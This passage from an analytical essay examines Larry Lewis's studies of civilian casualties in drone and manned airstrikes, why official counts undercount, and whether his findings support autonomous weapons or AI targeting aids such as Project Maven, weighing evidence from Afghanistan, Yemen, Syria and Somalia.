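Drone strikes are still about three times as likely to kill civilians. But their share of the deaths falls from 82% to 53%, and they kill fewer people per harmful operation, whereas Lewis calculated that they killed almost twice as many.

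The error may well be larger than one attack. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *July 2014 Update* (2014) gives minimum totals of 64 civilians killed in confirmed drone strikes, 24 in possible drone strikes, and 60 in all other covert operations. Lewis's 124 "drone" deaths are exactly 64 plus 60. It looks as though he put the deaths from missiles, jets and other weapons in the drone column and left only the possible drone strikes in the other. (The Bureau's table for the previous month has 34 where this one has 64, but its log lists 36 such deaths by the end of 2011, so 34 is probably a misprint.)

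If only 64 of the 152 deaths in Lewis's count came from confirmed drone strikes, those strikes killed about 0.9 civilians per operation, nearly the same as the 0.8 or so killed in other operations. Some of the 19 "drone strikes" that harmed civilians would also have to be counted as other operations, so the threefold gap in the frequency of harm may shrink as well.

Even if the deaths were sorted correctly, we could learn little about drones and manned aircraft from the comparison. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism lists at least 95 possible drone strikes, so these must make up most of Lewis's 107 "other operations". A strike counts as confirmed if three separate credible sources describe it as a drone strike or a US source acknowledges it (Ross and Serle, 2014). Strikes that kill civilians probably attract more reporters, which makes them more likely to be confirmed. That alone could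 make confirmed drone strikes look more harmful than the rest.

Lewis calls the Yemen result tentative but cites it as agreeing with human rights groups' claims about drones. It is too weak to corroborate those claims. The case against drones depends on the Afghan study.

### Why the official counts run low

Forces that mistake civilians for fighters before a strike often record them as dead fighters afterwards. They usually check the results from the air, with the same kind of video that misled them before the strike. In Uruzgan, the bright clothing revealed the mistake. If the vehicles had carried only men, the pilots might have seen nothing to make them stop.

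Lewis thinks this problem is worse in Pakistan and Yemen, where the United States rarely had troops who could visit the site of a strike. Rules for counting the dead can add to the problem. Under the law of war, forces must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Lewis argues that the same rule should apply when they count the dead, as he says it did for US forces in Afghanistan. Galey (2014) reported that Lewis also objected to any practice of counting people as enemies because they were close to a known target. Lewis didn't know whether the United States was doing this in Pakistan.

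Such errors would distort the measurements that Lewis wants to base his reviews on. When a strike kills four farmers whom the military records as militants, it has failed both to hit the enemy and to spare civilians, but the official data show four enemy dead and no civilian harm. Lewis's estimate that misidentification causes half of civilian casualties may also be too low, because a man whom forces mistook for a fighter is harder to recognise as a civilian than a child who dies next to a known commander.

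Outside counts can be too high, because neighbours may not know that a dead man belonged to an armed group, and armed groups sometimes invent civilian deaths. But at al-Majala the official count was clearly too low. About three weeks after the attack, General David Petraeus, then head of US Central Command, told Yemen's president that the only civilians killed were a militant's wife and two children, according to a leaked cable quoted by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. A commission of Yemen's parliament visited the site and named 44 civilians who had been killed. The monitoring group Airwars later counted at least 47.

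Al-Majala is also hard to classify as either collateral damage or misidentification. The strike killed its intended target, Saleh Mohammed al-Anbouri, so the other deaths look like collateral damage. But the United States was allegedly aiming at a training camp, and if the planners thought that everyone living there was a militant, they misidentified a whole hamlet.

More recent evidence suggests that these problems continued after the campaigns Lewis studied. Hathaway and Khan drew on more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties, which Khan, a journalist, obtained by suing the Pentagon. They also used visits to the sites of more than 100 incidents in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. They found that investigators relied too heavily on poor video, worked from incomplete strike logs and overlooked public information, and that units investigated themselves.

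One case is a 2019 strike at Baghuz, in Syria. The ground commander had received confirmation that no civilians were in the area. Afterwards an analyst wrote in a secure chat, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." The unit that ordered the strike also assessed the casualties. When the case became public two years later, Central Command said the strike had killed 16 fighters and four civilians. It did not classify another 60 of the dead as civilians, partly because women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms. Some of the 60 may have been fighters, but under the rule Lewis cites, anyone whose status was in doubt should have been counted as a civilian.

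In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike on a car in Kabul killed the driver, an aid worker for an American charity, and nine other civilians, including seven children in his family. The military believed he was an Islamic State operative with explosives in the car. US forces had made a similar mistake in Uruzgan eleven years earlier, when they also took civilians in a vehicle for attackers. Within weeks of the Kabul strike, the Pentagon called it a "tragic mistake".

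Hathaway and Khan conclude that mistakes of this kind are far more common than officials generally acknowledge, and that some are the predictable result of a system that learns too little from them. Lewis reached a very similar diagnosis from different records. However, Hathaway and Khan's records start from reports of civilian harm. They leave out unreported harm and strikes that went well, so they can't show how often strikes hit the wrong people.

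Hathaway and Khan argue that a reckless mistake can already be a war crime. But Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, argues that prosecuting more individuals won't prevent errors that come from a faulty system. She would put more weight on the duty of states to correct the system. She makes this argument in the part of the study on reform, which Khan did not work on.

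## Why did Lewis apply these findings to autonomous weapons and AI, and do they carry over?

In 2014, governments at the United Nations began discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. Many participants assumed that civilians would be safe enough if a person still made the final decision to fire. Lewis argued in *Redefining Human Control*, which CNA published in March 2018, that the evidence from Afghanistan contradicted this. His evidence shows that having a person make that decision isn't enough to protect civilians, but it doesn't show that the person is unnecessary. His later proposals for using AI to reduce civilian harm remain mostly untested.

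### The argument of 2018

Lewis starts from the mistakes people make when they decide to fire. He cites the Uruzgan strike and the large share of misidentification in Afghanistan. At a UN meeting in 2017, an observer worried that a machine couldn't recognise that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. Lewis answers that US soldiers in Afghanistan had themselves killed several people who seemed threatening but turned out to be mentally ill or impaired.

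He then argues that results in Afghanistan improved when forces made important decisions earlier in the targeting process. Planners considered the risks to civilians in advance and, for example, placed snipers where they would reduce the need for airstrikes. Analysts studied the local pattern of life. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Lewis concludes that human control should cover the whole targeting process, and that states should judge that control by how well it prevents inadvertent engagements, which are attacks that unintentionally hit civilians or friendly forces.

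The claim about Afghanistan is weaker because nobody has separated each reform's effect from the others'. Some of the reforms also changed what soldiers did just before firing, such as taking more time.

Lewis's friendly-fire cases support him better. Near Basra in 2003, two US pilots saw orange on some vehicles, thought it might mark friendly forces, and asked their controller. The controller said no friendly forces were near, so the pilots attacked and killed a British soldier. At Nasiriyah, Marines on the ground told US pilots that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. By Lewis's account, the pilots then killed at least 10 Marines there. In both cases the pilots fired after others gave them false information, and better judgement in the cockpit might not have prevented the deaths.

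Lewis uses self-driving cars to explain why he prefers outcomes to rules. An early study found that they were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, but were never at fault. They followed the rules without anticipating other drivers' mistakes. He wants autonomous weapons to do more than comply with the law of war, just as a good driver does more than obey the traffic rules. However, he later defends self-driving cars as less likely to "cause" accidents than human drivers, which judges them by fault rather than by outcomes.

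### The Patriot shoot-down

Lewis's most detailed example is from the invasion of Iraq. US forces had placed Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, in the Karbala Gap to protect advancing troops from a threatened chemical attack. On 2 April 2003, two Navy F/A-18C jets flew into the area on their way back from bombing Baghdad. An E-3 early warning aircraft was tracking them as friendly, but the Patriot system was tracking them as unknown because it hadn't matched its data to the E-3's.

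The system then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. The operator ordered the firing units into "operate" mode without examining the track. A few seconds later, the system fired automatically and killed the pilot.

A narrow view of human control would consider only the launch and perhaps the order to change modes. CNA's paper identifies five other points at which people could have intervened:

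- Planners could have put the battery somewhere else.
- Planners could have set up corridors for aircraft returning to base.
- The E-3 crew could have done more to build a shared picture of the airspace over existing data links.
- The Patriot operators could have kept track of nearby aircraft and compared their data with other sources. Their training and doctrine didn't emphasise this.
- The battery could have told a higher headquarters, which might have known more, what it was about to do.

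Some of these measures would have had bigger drawbacks than others. Moving the battery could have exposed troops to a chemical attack, and consulting a headquarters takes time that a real missile might not allow. Return corridors and better matching of tracks seem to have much smaller drawbacks. The list also omits the software error that started the sequence, although elsewhere in the paper Lewis calls for better testing.

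The case also supports his opponents' argument. The operator activated the system, and it fired without anyone examining this target and choosing to attack it. Information identifying the jets as friendly was available, so a rule requiring someone to check the track before each shot could have saved the pilot.

### AI that only suggests targets

Lewis also uses the Patriot case to warn that software can influence the use of force without being a weapon. People may trust a computer's classification or recommendation without questioning it. He compares this to drivers who leave everything to Tesla's Autopilot, and to the drone operations in Afghanistan, where good cameras and precise weapons led forces to adopt inadequate procedures. He wanted the UN talks to consider systems such as Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon launched in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI.

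In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) added that AI could make targeting decisions more opaque. He compared this to signature strikes, in which forces attack people because their behaviour fits a pattern, without knowing who they are. He thought military AI posed little risk of the outcomes people more commonly fear, such as AI destroying the world.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons still have the gap Lewis pointed out. In November 2026, states were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty. The treaty would not cover systems like Maven, because the UN definition of an autonomous weapon requires a single system to both select and strike a target, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of an article in The Intercept.

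Misplaced trust is also a problem for Lewis's approach. If AI does much of the early work, moving decisions earlier gives software more influence over them. The final human check then matters more, but it also becomes less reliable because the person making it has usually seen the software's recommendation.

### Where to start, and what the law might require

Lewis proposes a "crawl-walk-run" approach. States would first use autonomous weapons where there are few civilians or where targets are easy to recognise, such as under water or against missiles, military aircraft and armoured vehicles. They would learn from this before moving to harder settings. This is sensible for protecting civilians, but Lewis acknowledges that friendly fire remains a risk in air defence, one of his easier settings, where the Patriot shoot-down happened.

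He also suggests that the law might one day require autonomous weapons. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing how to attack, to minimise harm to civilians. If autonomous weapons harmed civilians less often than the alternatives, using them could count as such a precaution. States would check this by comparing the rates of inadvertent engagements for autonomous weapons and the alternatives.

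The legal argument is reasonable if the comparison behind it is sound, but that is hard to achieve. Lewis's comparisons of drones and manned aircraft did not adjust for the type of mission. An autonomous weapon that had only fired at missiles over the sea, for example, would have an excellent record, but that record would not show whether the weapon was safe to use in a city.

### The case for control over each attack

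Article 36, a British campaign group, argued in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) that people must control individual attacks. Lewis describes this position as treating a human in the loop as a panacea, which is unfair because Article 36 also asked for predictable technology, accurate information about where the weapon would operate, and accountability.

The position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is closer to Lewis's. According to CNA, the ICRC wanted human control during development, activation and operation, along with limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, surroundings and time in use. But it thought a person would probably still have to control the final step, by firing the weapon or being able to stop it. The ICRC reasons that the law of war binds people, who must judge each attack in its circumstances. In 2021, it called for a ban on autonomous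 weapons that target people.

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini give three reasons for human control of weapons. A person can stop a malfunctioning weapon before it hits civilians, someone remains accountable for the attack, and a moral agent decides whether to kill. They accept exceptions for some defensive systems, but otherwise want a person to choose or approve the targets.

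Lewis's evidence bears only on the first of these reasons. A machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers could still leave nobody accountable, and some people would still object to a machine deciding to kill. Lewis does not try to settle the moral question, but he cites the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who see no moral dilemma if autonomous weapons pose less risk to civilians than human soldiers do.

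Even for preventing mistakes, Lewis's cases can't show how well the final check works, because he again chose only incidents that went wrong. When someone decides not to fire, there are usually no casualties to investigate.

His work does include a few cases where the check worked. The Uruzgan pilots stopped firing when they saw women's clothing, perhaps in time to save some of the passengers. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew moved to get a different view, saw that the two were children, and held fire. In another example, haze might have hidden a checkpoint soldier's warning flare from an approaching driver, so the soldier fired a second flare instead of shooting at the car, and the driver stopped.

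These people noticed something that earlier planning had missed. Removing them would remove a safeguard, and Lewis offers no evidence that better planning would fully replace it. He writes that human judgement "remains essential", but that this doesn't require "a finger on a trigger". The evidence supports his case for earlier safeguards but gives much less reason to remove the person at the trigger, except perhaps in defending against fast missiles, when a person may have no time to judge.

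### Using AI to protect civilians

In their 2022 report, Lewis and his CNA colleague Andrew Ilachinski examine how AI could reduce civilian harm. They draw on CNA's analyses of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. They give the number of incidents as "about 2,000" in one place and "several thousand" in others.

Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentification into misperception, in which civilians look or behave like a threat, and misassociation, in which forces attach correct information about an enemy to the wrong person or vehicle. In most of the collateral damage cases they reviewed, forces had not expected the damage, for much the same reasons that Hathaway and Khan list. CNA's 2023 summary lists 12 pathways to harm.

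The report suggests four uses of AI as starting points:

| Proposed use | Problem it addresses | Field tests mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Warn when people enter the area around a target | Collateral damage | None |
| Compare new images with those behind the estimate of collateral damage | Collateral damage | None |
| Warn that a tracked vehicle is no longer the original one | Misassociation | None |
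| Recognise symbols such as the red cross on hospitals | Attacks on protected sites | Experiments by Australian forces |

The underlying techniques already existed, and the authors note that object recognition like Maven's could provide the first warning. But a technique that works elsewhere may fail on poor video from a war zone. They say operators can miss protected symbols because infrared cameras make colours hard to distinguish. Software using the same cameras would also struggle to distinguish the colours.

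None of the four starting points deals directly with misperception, which was the problem in Uruzgan and in the case of the girls cutting grass. The most relevant idea in the report is a tool to build a fuller picture of civilian life, but it is not one of the starting points. It is probably also the hardest to build, because it has to interpret what people are doing.

The authors apply their ideas to the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul. A warning about people entering the area might have made the crew pause. A record of civilian sites might have shown that the driver had stopped at an aid organisation's office, which would have counted against the theory that he was a bomber. Both suggestions are plausible, but they are made in hindsight. The second also depends mainly on having a good list of aid offices, with or without AI.

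The report matches AI applications to 26 elements of civilian protection, from planning to learning lessons, and finds an average of 7.3 applications for each. The authors take this as a strong sign of untapped potential, but they matched the applications using their own judgement of what is plausible, so the average is little evidence of what would work. They are more cautious about whether anyone will try these applications, noting that they saw no military seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians.

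### Minab and Somalia

On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. Reports attribute the strike to outdated target data, and the role of AI is disputed. If the reports are right, the case supports Lewis's emphasis on the whole targeting process, because either a person approving the strike or an AI system could easily have made the same mistake with the same data. Lewis and Ilachinski had warned that target data can omit buildings or miss a change of use, such as when a warehouse becomes a religious centre. Comparing old and new images might catch such a change, but only if forces have recent images and check them before the strike.

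The evidence from Somalia covers many more strikes. Maven's AI arrived at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept. It compares strikes that Airwars attributed to US forces in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
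|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 32 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, a difference this large would arise roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

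Maven may partly explain the larger number of strikes, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting. But the rules had also changed. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed Obama's near-certainty standard there. Donald Bolduc, who then headed US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

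The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under both sets of rules. Comparing only those nine months with the next two years would be a fairer test of Maven, though with fewer strikes. The analysis offers no sign that Maven made strikes safer, but it can't show that Maven made them more dangerous.

The Pentagon introduced Maven in almost the opposite way to Lewis's crawl-walk-run approach. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US conflicts. Manson also reports in her book on Maven that Maven's first models were less than 30% accurate at detecting objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10% accurate. Bot Mutiny notes that these figures may not apply to Somalia, where the programme had collected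 its first training footage.

A case from Syria resembles what Lewis had warned about. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi identifies the victims as three farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. Someone still had to decide whether the vehicle was hostile, and it isn't clear whether the commander trusted the software too much or would have attacked any vehicle so close to the raid.

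Lewis's approach would require comparing strikes with and without AI, so the military would have to record which strikes used it. In March 2026, a US military spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no way of knowing" whether the military had used AI in specific strikes. The two organizations had asked about a February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally.
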